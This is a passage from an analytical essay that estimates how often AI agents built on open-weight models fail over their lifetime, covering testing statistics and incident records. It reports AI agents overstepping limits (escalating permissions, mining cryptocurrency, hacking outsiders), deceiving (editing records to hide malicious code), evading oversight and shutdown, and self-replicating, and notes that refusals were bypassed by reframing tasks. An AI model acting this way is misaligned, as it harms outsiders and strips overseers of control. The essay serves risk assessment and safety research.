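Forgotten servers explain only part of this. Half of the internet addresses in the study appeared on five days or fewer, and only about one in ten appeared on 90 days or more. A server can change its address, so these figures understate how long machines last. Even so, with this much turnover, people were probably still installing Llama 3 on new servers long after better models were available. Old tutorials and habit would be enough to explain that.

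The study counted installed models, though, not runs. The most common was SmolLM2 with 135 million parameters, a tiny model that is probably a poor agent. People who leave a server open to the internet may also be less attentive than most and slower to replace their models.

Other evidence suggests that many users use only one model at a time. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* reports that only about 36% of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in the latest month of its data, and that the median application sent all its tokens to one. Aubakirova and colleagues followed groups of users who started with a model in the same month. Most groups shrank quickly, but about 40% of those who began with either of two closed models, Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it five months later. The study found no group of DeepSeek users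 that stayed at a comparable rate, although some who had left came back after trying other models.

A model is most likely to stay in use after its popularity fades when nobody has to choose it again for each task. A manufacturer that has tested a product with one version may keep that version for the life of the product, because a newer one could behave differently and would need new tests. A device with no internet connection keeps its model until somebody updates it by hand. An agent that sorts a company's invoices every night will keep running until somebody turns it off, perhaps years after the employee who set it up has left.

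A modest number of these devices could match the use of a popular model. If 10,000 devices each started one run an hour, they would make 240,000 runs a day, and the number wouldn't fall when a successor to their model came out. But such runs are repetitive. An agent that has sorted invoices safely for a year has probably met most of what the job involves, so another year of the same work may be less risky than the same number of runs by new users with new tasks. The risk rises again when something around the agent changes, such as the invoice format or the software that stores the invoices.

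None of these sources tracks the agent runs of one open-weight model from its release until people stop using it. OpenRouter could supply much of the missing data, because it already records the date, the model and whether the response ended with a tool call. It would need to publish absolute numbers for each exact model version by months since release, and mark which requests belong to the same run. For models on private hardware, harness developers could ask users for permission to collect the model's name and a daily count of runs. Offline devices would still be missing, and sales figures may be the best substitute for them.

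### Changes that affect the failure rate

A model has no single failure rate that its developer could measure before release, because the rate also depends on the harness, tools, permissions and task. For example, an agent clearing disk space might mistake a company's live records for old copies and issue a command to delete them. The command produces only an error message if the operator has given the agent read-only access, but it deletes the records if the agent has administrator's rights. Only the deletion is an agent failure, even though the weights and the mistake are the same in both cases.

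Those conditions can change a lot while the weights stay the same. Agentic use accounted for under 9% of OpenRouter's tokens in September 2025 and over three quarters a year later. A developer who released a model in the summer of 2025 and tested it mainly on writing text would have learned little about how it behaves with access to files and a command line.

Operators can also change the weights, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples they choose. Özcan and colleagues write that anyone who has a model's weights can get around its built-in safeguards with little cost or effort, and that methods for doing so have kept pace with newer safeguards. The ability to get around safeguards matters most when people want to misuse a model.

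Their warning about accidents is more relevant to agent failures. They cite a study of the durability of safety training, which found that well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for another purpose. The changes may be small and look harmless, and standard tests often fail to detect the damage. This shows that an operator can make a model less safe without knowing it, but not how often that happens or how much it adds to an agent's failure rate. The effect could be small for an agent that works only on a company's own files, and larger for one that reads messages from strangers, if the weakened training helped keep the model from obeying harmful instructions in them.

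A model can also become more capable after its release. For example, anyone could later turn Llama 3 405B into a reasoning model cheaply by training it on s1, a dataset of problems worked through at length before the answer. A thousand of these examples can't teach a model much new mathematics or programming. Most of the gain presumably comes from getting the model to use knowledge it already has, which would explain why the conversion is so cheap.

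For agents, this kind of change could affect both exposure and the failure rate. People may give longer tasks to a model that reasons at length, so each run would contain more actions and more chances for a mistake. They may also use it for work the original version could not do. But a model that thinks through a plan before acting may catch errors it would otherwise have made. Nobody could have measured the net effect when the model came out, because the dataset did not yet exist.

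The commenter who raised this case concluded more broadly that once developers learn how to produce an ability in a leading model, others may be able to bring it out in older open-weight models through fine-tuning and better harnesses. On this view, the abilities testers find at release are a poor guide to what a model may eventually do, and better guides are the computing power used to train it and how well it predicts text. Judging models by these measures seems a sensible precaution, but the conclusion is a prediction from one case, and the commenter described what was possible without naming anyone who had converted the 405B model.

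The commenter also acknowledged that few people would bother, because DeepSeek-R1 was already available with open weights, reasoned at length without conversion, and cost much less to run. If newer open-weight models usually have a new ability first, operators will mostly switch to them instead of upgrading old ones. Upgrades to old models would then matter mainly for operators who can't easily switch, or when developers have stopped releasing strong open-weight models.

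### Repairs, and how they spread

Access to the weights also lets operators make a model safer. If an agent keeps mistaking live records for old copies, its operator can fine-tune it on examples of the right decision and can publish the corrected version for others. Changing the harness is often easier. The operator can set it to move files to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them, restrict the agent to one directory, or require a person's approval before any step that can't be undone. These changes can prevent the failure even if the model keeps making the mistake, and operators can make them without waiting for the developer.

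Openness may help people find such repairs. Mazin Gilbert, executive director of the Agentic AI Foundation, told Cybernews that everyone can see the vulnerabilities of open models, so people can fix them. He added that the business deploying a model has to make sure somebody does. This is the opinion of someone whose organisation is part of the Linux Foundation, a long-standing home of open-source software. It probably holds better for harness code than for weights, because a programmer can find a faulty line by reading the code, but nobody can find a tendency to delete the wrong files by reading billions of numbers. Access to the weights does allow unlimited private testing and retraining.

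The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the developer of an open-weight model can't ensure that users adopt an update. Xu and colleagues measured something similar when they tracked five security flaws in Ollama, a program for running such models. Between 0.4% and 2.9% of the servers with a version that predated the fix had upgraded by the end of the study.

Even so, the share of servers with outdated software fell quickly for some of the flaws, from 55% to 24% in seven months for one and from 61% to 41% in two months for another. The decline came almost entirely from old servers disappearing and new ones arriving with newer software, and owners updating their servers contributed very little. For the oldest flaw, the share rose slightly, from 7.9% to 9.3%, because a release from 2024 remained popular.

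These figures are for server software, and owners of exposed servers may be unusually careless. If fixes to harnesses spread similarly, the failure rate would fall fairly quickly for new installations and barely at all for ones that people set up and leave alone. The rapid turnover that shortens a model's life would also help spread fixes.

The reduction in expected failures depends on which runs use the repairs. If a better harness cuts the failure rate to a hundredth of its original value and 90% of runs use it, the expected number of failures falls by about 89%. About 92% of the remaining failures then come from the 10% of runs without it.

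Now suppose that, within that 10%, a tenth of the runs (1% of the total) have such wide permissions that they fail at 100 times the original rate. The expected number of failures is then about 1.1 times the original number, so this 1% cancels out the improvement in the 90%. If these runs failed at only ten times the original rate, the expected number would be a fifth of the original.

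## How often agents fail, and what tests can show

Developers can measure an agent's failure rate before release by running it many times and counting the failures. If the failure is rare, the count will usually be zero, but a count of zero does not rule out a surprisingly high rate.

With a failure rate of p, the chance that n independent runs all pass is about e^(−pn), which drops to 5% when pn is about 3. So a tester who sees no failures in n runs can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n, a result that statisticians call the rule of three. (The 95% describes the method. If p were any higher, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. The probability that p really is below the limit also depends on the tester's credences before the test.)

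Ten thousand clean runs therefore put an upper bound on p of about 3 in 10,000. In the earlier example of a model whose use halves every 180 days, operators start about 26 million runs over its life. At 3 in 10,000, those runs would contain about 7,800 failures, but the test result is also consistent with zero failures.

A larger test helps only in proportion to its size. To show that the chance of any failure in 26 million runs is at most about 5%, a tester would need 60 times as many clean runs, or about 1.56 billion. If each run takes 50 requests of 50,000 tokens, those runs would use about eight times as many tokens as OpenRouter handled in the first 27 days of September 2026.

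Software engineers have known about this limit for decades. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing could not establish the very low failure rates life-critical software needs, because the tests would take far too long. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued the same year that if a system has run for some period without failing, an assessor with no other evidence can give it only about an even chance of running that long again without a failure.

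Showing that a failure will happen takes much less testing. Suppose the tester sees one failure in the 10,000 runs. If p were below about 5 in a million, the test would have had less than a 5% chance of producing any failure. With 95% confidence, p is at least that high, so 26 million similar runs would contain at least 130 failures on average. A small test can therefore support the claim that a failure is nearly certain somewhere, if the failure is common enough to appear in the test. An agent that fails once in ten million runs has only a 0.1% chance of failing in a test of 10,000.

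### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A count of failures doesn't distinguish runs that nearly went wrong from runs that were never in danger. Jones and colleagues, whose formula for aggregate risk appeared earlier, found a way to use the near misses.

The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that the model's answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. For example, a model might refuse the same query 99 times and give dangerous instructions once. A tester can estimate this probability by sampling many answers. If the behaviour is one exact sentence, the tester can calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token. The tester can therefore measure an elicitation probability of one in a million even if nobody has ever seen the query produce the harmful answer.

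Much of the risk comes from the few queries most likely to elicit a failure. A test of 1,000 queries shows roughly how dangerous the worst query in 100 is, and the worst in 1,000. A deployment with 100,000 queries will probably include a worse one, and the problem is to estimate how much worse.

For this they use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three standard patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. They convert each elicitation probability q into a score, −log(−log q), which rises with q. If the Gumbel assumption holds, plotting the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score against that score gives a nearly straight line at the highest scores. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the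 test and extend it to queries rarer than any in the test.

In terms of the original probabilities, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent by the same factor. In this invented example, the exponent falls by a third each time:

| Worst query in | Elicitation probability | Power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1 million | −6 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 | −4 |
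| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 | −2.67 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 | −1.78 |

Even the worst query in the 1,000-query test almost never produces the harmful answer, so the test results would not have looked alarming. But a deployment with 100,000 queries would probably include one that produces the harmful answer about once in every 60 attempts.

To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small subsets and compared them with what they found in larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, with test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was still a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), so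 the remaining forecasts must have missed by more than a factor of a thousand on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, was too low 72% of the time.

Those experiments concern misuse, but another set is closer to agent failure because it has no hostile user. Operators usually give a model a system prompt, which contains standing instructions such as acting as a medical assistant or a sales agent. Some system prompts may unintentionally make the model behave worse. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions, each with two possible actions. One action would have the model seek power, avoid being shut down, or copy itself or important information elsewhere. They defined the elicitation probability as the chance that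 the model chose that action.

The forecasts for the worst system prompt were off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. In the harder cases, where no system prompt in the test had made the model favour the bad action, the average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues also forecast what share of system prompts would make the model choose the bad action when none in the test had done so. These forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

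These results are encouraging for the method, but they provide little evidence about p for agents. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions might not reflect what it does when it can respond freely. An agent's dangerous step may also come after fifty earlier ones and depend on what its tools returned. A tester could estimate the chance of that step by saving a run just before it and sampling the next command many times, but would need to know which step to examine.

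The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distributions differ, and their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests. They suggest that developers build representative tests from past usage or a small trial release and, after launch, keep measuring how close the model is to producing the behaviour.

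That advice suits a provider, which can sample its own customers' requests. The developer of an open-weight model sees only the use that passes through its own servers. Operators also give the model tools and tasks that the developer never tried. If they fine-tune it, the elicitation probability of even an identical query may change, so the old measurements are no longer reliable. But open weights make measurement easier, because anyone can read the model's exact token probabilities. A company that plans to run an open-weight agent on its invoices could make a forecast for its own prompts and tools, which would be more relevant to its risk than one the developer made before release.

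### Incidents without a count of runs

Records of real incidents avoid the problem of artificial tests because the failures have already happened. But calculating a failure rate from these records also requires knowing how many runs had no failure.

One such record, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR, a research group that evaluates what AI agents can do, found 18 of them in its own tests. It chose these as the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. Another 24 incidents came from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's reports on three Claude models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies supplied the last two anonymously.

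The catalogue shows what kinds of failure occur but not how often, because METR gives no number of runs and chose the incidents for their interest. In 25 of the incidents the agent both went beyond its task and tried to hide something, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring, where someone applied it, could have caught every case. Anthropic features heavily in the catalogue at least as much because of how much it published as because of how its models behave. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

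A larger collection comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs searched the social network X for posts sharing evidence that AI systems had covertly pursued goals their users did not have, or done something similar. Their search terms matched 3,391,950 posts from October 2025 to March 2026, all with an image or a link to a conversation. A language model screened these for anything suspicious and kept 183,420. A stronger model then scored each of those from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents that scored at least 5.

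Dividing the 698 incidents by the 183,420 posts gives 0.4%, but this is not a failure rate, because the posts had already passed a screen for suspicious behaviour. Even the original 3.4 million posts contained words that suggested scheming or surprise. People whose agents worked without incident had no reason to post about it. Some of the incidents also involve chatbots rather than agents. Grok, for example, told a user over several months about review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist.

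The trend is hard to interpret too. Incidents rose by a factor of 4.9, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while suspicious posts rose by a factor of only 1.7. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that agents could have become more likely to misbehave, but also that there could have been more agents, people could have used them more intensively, or what people report could have changed. Several popular agent models and harnesses came out during those months. If p stayed constant, five times as many runs would produce about the same increase.

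The centre has continued the count as the Loss of Control Observatory. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 since the start of the year. Software developers posted most of them. In one case, an agent working for a gym member in Australia removed somebody else from the waiting list for a popular class so its user could have the place.

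The estimated failure rate depends heavily on the missing information. If people ran agents five million times a day in July, 300 incidents would be about one for every 500,000 runs. But if users noticed and posted only one failure in a thousand, the true rate would be about one in 500. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than the number in their data, but say nobody can tell by how much without developers' internal records.

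An incident report can still show that a particular kind of failure has a rate above zero for the model and harness involved. Agents have already caused many kinds of data loss, so no forecast is needed to claim that such failures will occur somewhere. Claude Code, a coding agent, ran a command that deleted an entire production system, including 2.5 years of students' submitted work. Google's Antigravity, asked to clear a cache, wiped a user's whole drive. Most of the harms in the collection were smaller or easy to reverse, and none were catastrophic. The accumulation argument is still needed for worse failures, which nobody has yet seen.

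### Ten runs out of 122

The number of runs is known for an accident at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in July 2026 in which seven models worked as agents on a cybersecurity challenge, for a total of 122 runs. In ten of those runs, the agent went beyond the challenge and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions.

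In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to pressure a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI was not monitoring the runs as they happened, and discovered the activity after its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network.

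The behaviour appeared in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%, but the rate differed between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 showed it in nine of 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The other five models never showed it in a combined 44 runs, though by the rule of three their true rate could still be as high as about 7%.

The runs were not independent either, a small example of the clustering described earlier. One agent posted public instructions on the code-hosting site GitHub for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. AISI says most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity.

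More importantly, the conditions were far from ordinary use. The task was to break into computer systems, as it was when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. AISI had given the agents open internet access, had the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) turned off, and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, although others misbehaved with correct instructions. AISI reported the incident itself, which somewhat hurt its reputation for careful testing, and GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service. Both facts are evidence against a suspicion that the law firm Pinsent Masons says some commentators held, that the incident was a publicity stunt to show off the models' power.

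AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. The 8% is best read as a rate for one unusual set of conditions. To estimate p for ordinary use, an assessor would need to know what share of ordinary runs meet similar conditions, which nobody has measured. If one run in 100,000 met them, and agents failed at the same rate, this kind of failure would occur about once in 1.2 million runs, or 21 times in 26 million. If one run in ten million met them, the expected number of failures in 26 million runs would be 0.2.

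Some of the conditions are less unusual for open-weight models. Switching off a closed model's classifiers takes special permission from its provider, but someone who runs an open-weight model privately has no such classifiers unless they install them. Many operators also let their agents use the internet freely. The task therefore limits how well AISI's result applies to open-weight models more than the missing classifiers do, since few people ask an agent to break into a network. Another difference is that all the failures came from two of the strongest closed models.

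### Open-weight and closed models under the same test

An argument aimed specifically at open weights would be stronger if open-weight models failed more often than closed ones. Tests that give both kinds the same tasks can help show whether they do, even if the tasks are too unusual to measure p itself.

The difference between closed and open-weight models is modest in *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents hold back when they should. Each of its 263 pairs of tasks has one that the agent should carry out and one in which it should hold back. The test compared 11 closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with six open-weight models: DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and gpt-oss-120b. The two groups did about equally well on the tasks they should carry out, but the closed models were right 9.4 percentage points more often when they should have held back.

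A gap that large would appear by chance about 4% of the time if the groups did not really differ. With only six open-weight models, this is fairly weak evidence of a difference. Models in general also did worse when they had to hold back. On average, 10 of the 17 passed a task of that kind, compared with 13 or 14 for a task they should carry out. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and the open-weight GLM-5, acted correctly in one half of a pair but failed to hold back in the other. A strong tendency to finish its task may make an agent both more useful and more dangerous.

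*The Shadow Self* (2026) reports how often models took risky actions in scenarios that gave them different motives to do so. The two DeepSeek models are open-weight, and the rest are closed:

| Model | Goal conflict | Avoiding oversight | Power-seeking | Taking a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 26% | 24% | 20% | 33% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 27% | 21% | 20% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 24% | 19% | 17% | 28% |
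| Gemini 2.5 | 20% | 24% | 17% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 16% | 20% | 14% | 20% |
| Claude 4.5 | 10% | 10% | 5% | 14% |

DeepSeek V3 did two to four times worse than Claude 4.5, but only slightly worse than Claude 3.5, which is closer to it in age. The two Claude versions differed more from each other than DeepSeek V3 did from Claude 3.5, so a model's release date and its developer's safety training may explain much of what looks like an effect of openness.

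These percentages describe how the models behaved in the test scenarios, and rates in ordinary use could be very different. In 577 of the 1,396 scenarios, none of the 21 models in the study did anything risky. The rates also vary widely by kind of action. All six models in the table resorted to blackmail about 1% of the time or less, but they disclosed sensitive data in 18% to 49% of cases. An assessor who used one of these numbers as a general failure rate would be badly wrong for most kinds of failure.

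Newer open-weight models look better in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which tested 12 models in multi-step scenarios and used four language models to judge the results. The study found no consistent split between open and closed models. GLM-5.1 came second only to the Claude models, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did better than V3.2. Llama-3.3-70B, an older open-weight model, did worst, but the closed models Doubao-Seed-1.6 and Gemini-2.5-Flash were also among the worst. The study labels its measure ASR, which usually stands for attack success rate, so some scenarios may involve someone trying to provoke the harm.

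If an open-weight model failed three times as often as a closed one with the same exposure, the expected number of failures in the example of fading use would rise from 0.26 to 0.78, and the chance of at least one from 23% to 54%. That is a large change, but operators can make a much larger one through permissions and harnesses, and the uncertainty about p covers several powers of ten. These tests run every model under the same conditions, so they can't show whether open-weight agents fail more often in practice because their operators are less careful.

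### The ROME agent

Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (March 2026) describes a widely reported case in which ROME, an agent from a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, tried to mine cryptocurrency during its training. heise online's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training* says ROME was intended for programming and built on Qwen3, from Alibaba's series of open-weight models.

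*Let It Flow* (2025), the developers' paper, describes the incident in a section on safety training. The team was having the agent attempt large numbers of programming tasks to produce training data when Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. These included attempts to probe the internal network and traffic resembling cryptocurrency mining. The developers write that the behaviour arose "without any explicit instruction" and outside the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain the agent.

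According to further passages quoted by Tom's Hardware, the agent opened a connection from an Alibaba server to an outside address, which could let someone bypass the firewall, and diverted processors from training to mining. Neither action was part of the tasks or needed to complete them. According to heise online, the developers rule out hidden instructions planted by an outsider.

This fits the definition of an agent failure because the developers were the operators, and they wanted working code. But the account comes only from the developers, and the model was still in training. This kind of training encourages an agent to try many different actions, including some that a finished model might never take. The paper mentions 76,000 tasks and records in its final training data, but the team filtered those heavily, so that figure is not a count of the runs in which mining might have occurred.

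The team learned of the problem from the firewall, not from their training metrics. An operator who checked only whether the agent finished its programming tasks might have missed it, and someone running an agent at home may have no firewall that reports such traffic. Any count that relies on operators' reports would then miss failures like this.

### Faults or disobedience

A sceptic may object that many of these incidents are ordinary software faults and that words like "scheming" make them sound like disobedience. Programs deleted the wrong files long before language models existed. When Antigravity wiped a drive after a request to clear the cache, the simplest explanation is that it ran the right sort of command on the wrong folder, an error that a backup script with no goals could also make.

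Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept much of this. They write that poor understanding of instructions, or a failure to foresee consequences, may better explain the most harmful incidents in their collection, including the deleted databases and a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud service. Some of the other evidence is the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached its decision. The researchers told the scoring model to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, and its scores agreed with those of human reviewers about as well as the reviewers' scores agreed with each other. But that check covered only 52 posts, and the reviewers could have made the same mistakes.

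The objection matters less for the accumulation argument than it first appears, because any unrequested harm counts as an agent failure, whatever caused it. An agent that wipes a drive by mistake does as much damage as one that wipes it on purpose. Shaffer Shane and colleagues removed ordinary errors, so they left out many failures that belong in the expected number. If the sceptic is right, the first serious failure could even be more likely, because nobody doubts that complicated software has faults.

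The cause matters more for predicting how p will change. Misunderstandings should become rarer as models improve, so later models might fail less often on the same work. A tendency to finish the task no matter what may not decline in the same way, since more capable agents are better at finding ways around obstacles.

It also affects how well precautions work. Read-only access stops an agent that has mistaken one folder for another, but some agents in the collection got past such barriers. One, blocked from deleting files, found another way to delete them. A Gemini agent that was allowed only to make plans reportedly started a second agent with permission to change the code. OpenAI's Codex noted in its reasoning that it had read-only access, then raised its own permissions and wrote to the disk. A sceptic can also blame these cases on faults in the model's training or in the software that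 was supposed to enforce the limits. But an operator who estimates the benefit of a restriction from its effect on simple mistakes will expect too much of it. If one failure in ten comes from an agent that works around the restriction, a restriction that stops every simple mistake will reduce p only to a tenth of its former value.

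## When one failure is enough

One failure can do damage for much longer than another. When an agent deletes a company's files, the deletion is over in seconds, but if it copies itself onto strangers' computers, the copies could go on doing damage for years.

The chance of at least one failure measures danger well only if later failures would add little to the harm of the first. If each failure does about as much harm as the one before, the total harm depends on how many there are, and expected loss is the better measure. Expected loss is the expected number of failures multiplied by the average loss from each.

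Ranking dangers by the chance of at least one failure can give the opposite order from ranking them by expected loss. Suppose one model will cause seven independent failures on average, at $1,000 each. The chance of at least one failure is 99.9%, but the expected loss is only $7,000. Another model has a 1% chance of a single failure that costs $10 million, so its expected loss is $100,000.

Judging precautions by the chance of at least one failure can also wrongly make them look pointless. If a better harness cut the expected number of failures from 10 to 5, that chance would fall only from 99.995% to 99.3%, but the expected loss would halve.

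### Three classes of harm

Some failures damage only the operator, as when Google's Antigravity wiped a user's drive. The operator chose to run the agent and can weigh the risk against the agent's usefulness. At a failure rate of 1 in 10 million and an average loss of $100,000, the expected loss is one cent per run. Many operators would accept that, even though such a failure is nearly certain to happen to somebody.

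Other failures damage outsiders but end with the run. In AISI's July test, for example, agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that, alongside AISI's announcement, OpenAI disclosed another case of its models hacking companies. Outsiders had no say in whether the agent ran, and the operator may never pay for the damage, so operators have less reason to prevent it. The losses still add up across runs, so expected loss remains the right measure, even for a rare but enormous loss such as an attack that disables a hospital network. The exception is harm so great that nobody could recover from it, because a second failure would then add nothing.

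A self-sustaining failure continues or spreads without any operator keeping it going. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the extreme case, rogue replication, in which agents copy themselves, secure computing power and evade shutdown, so that the population outlives its original task. After that, the harm no longer depends on how many runs operators start. A single case may therefore be enough, although it could also die out within a day, or last for years and do little harm.

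Ordinary computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, show how much damage one release can cause. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from 2017. WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, and NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage. People built both worms, so these were cases of misuse, but the damage spread as it would after an accident.

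### The stages of a serious failure

For an agent failure to become self-sustaining, the agent has to take a harmful action, have the access to carry it out, avoid being stopped, and then keep going after its run should have ended. The failure rate for the whole sequence is the product of the rates at each stage. The shares in this table are invented, and the total of 26 million runs comes from the earlier example of fading use:

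| Stage | Share of remaining cases that pass it | Expected number left |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to copy itself elsewhere | 1 in 10,000 runs | 2,600 |
| It has enough access to succeed | 1 in 20 | 130 |
| Nobody stops it | 1 in 10 | 13 |
| The copy persists | 1 in 100 | 0.13 |

The failure rate for the complete sequence is 1 in 200 million, and the chance of at least one such failure is about 12%. A tester who measured only the first stage would find a rate of 1 in 10,000, which would be right for attempts but 20,000 times too high for self-sustaining failures.

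Each share has to be measured among the cases that passed the earlier stages. If 5% of all runs have wide access, 10% have nobody watching, and the two are unrelated, then 0.5% of runs have both problems. But an operator who carelessly grants wide access may also neglect monitoring. If every run with wide access went unwatched, the share at the third stage would be 100% instead of 10%. The expected number of self-sustaining failures would rise to 1.3, and the chance of at least one to 73%.

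A model's ability can also affect several stages together, because the skills that help an agent get around a permission may also help it avoid detection and find somewhere else to run. If a new model doubled the share that passed each of the last three stages, the final rate would rise eightfold. Sometimes the way an agent passes one stage makes it less likely to pass another. For example, an agent that needs hundreds of clumsy attempts to gain access is easier to notice.

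RepliBench, a set of tests by Black, Stickland and colleagues, divides self-copying into obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, setting them up on new machines and persisting there. An agent running on a closed model would have to steal its weights from the developer, but one running on an open-weight model can download them.

The other obstacles remain. AISI, which developed RepliBench, found that models did consistently well at obtaining computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep their access. It also cautions that a model could succeed at each task separately and still be unable to complete the whole sequence.

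### How a failure spreads

Suppose one agent has started to copy itself. Let R be the average number of working successors that each copy leaves before it stops or somebody shuts it down. The original leaves R successors on average, they leave R² between them, and so on. If R is below 1, the average size of the whole chain, including the original, is

1 + R + R² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

At R = 0.9, a chain averages 10 copies and then ends.

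When R is above 1, the average number of copies grows with each generation. A particular chain can still die out early if the first few copies happen to leave no successors. Let s be the chance that a chain lasts, and assume that the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern when many independent attempts each have a small chance of success. The number of successors whose own chains last is then also Poisson-distributed, with an average of R × s. The original chain dies out only if that number is zero, which has a probability of e^(−Rs). So s has to satisfy

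s = 1 − e^(−Rs)

For R up to 1, the only solution is s = 0, so every chain dies out. At R = 1.5, s is 58%.

The last column of this table returns to the earlier example of ten years of steady use, with 3.65 expected failures, and assumes that each failure starts a separate chain:

| R | Average size of a chain | Chance that one chain lasts | Chance that at least one lasts, from 3.65 expected failures |
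|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 copies | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 copies | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | no limit | 18% | 47% |
| 1.5 | no limit | 58% | 88% |
| 2 | no limit | 80% | 95% |

For this class of harm, R can matter more than the failure rate. At R = 1.1, halving the failure rate would reduce the chance of a lasting chain from 47% to 27%. Lowering R to 0.9 instead would reduce that chance to zero, although the failures would still produce about 36 copies in total.

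The chance that a chain lasts also depends on how much the number of successors varies between copies. Copies might land in very different places, so that most achieve little and a few find many victims. If the number of successors followed a geometric distribution, which is more uneven than the Poisson, 40% of copies would leave none at R = 1.5, compared with 22% under the Poisson. The chance that a chain lasts would drop from 58% to 33%.

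R will also change as a chain grows. It falls as the copies use up vulnerable machines and defenders learn what to look for, but it could rise if copies learn from one another. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* describes an experiment in which copies of a small open-weight model left notes for their successors, and the success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation. If R rose in the same proportion, from 0.9 in the first generation to about 1.7 in the fifth, and then stayed there, a chain would have about a 34% chance of lasting, compared with no chance at a constant R of 0.9.

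### Agents told to copy themselves

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether agents could break into another machine and set up a working copy of their own model and harness there. They gave each agent a named target with one easily exploited flaw and no defences. Three open-weight Qwen models succeeded in 6–33% of attempts, depending on the model and the set-up. A fourth failed in all 25 attempts. These figures exclude attempts in which the agent refused.

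The results for one of the models, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, show how the success rates of successive stages multiply. It refused in 77 of 124 attempts. In the other 47, it gained full control of the target 30 times, started the copying step 15 times, found its own model files 12 times and transferred them 9 times. All nine copies worked, so it succeeded in 19% of the attempts it accepted and 7% of all attempts.

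Many attempts failed between the break-in and the copying. Air and colleagues write that when an agent failed after it started copying, it had typically run out of room for text in its working memory or the transfer had timed out, and it rarely failed for lack of skill. A better harness might fix both problems. The refusals are also uncertain protection, because the researchers could often avoid them by presenting the task as a hacking contest or a safety evaluation.

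Closed models did better at the break-in and copying, though they copied Qwen's weights because they can't access their own. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in 6%. If open-weight models continue to follow a few months behind closed ones, their success rates should rise too.

Air and colleagues then had successful copies attack new targets. The success rate fell to 9% at the second step and 6% at the third, though the flaw to exploit also changed at each step. At those rates, with one attempt per step, about 1 in 1,000 chains would produce three copies in a row. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B completed such a chain after a single prompt, copying itself across four machines on three continents in 2 hours 41 minutes.

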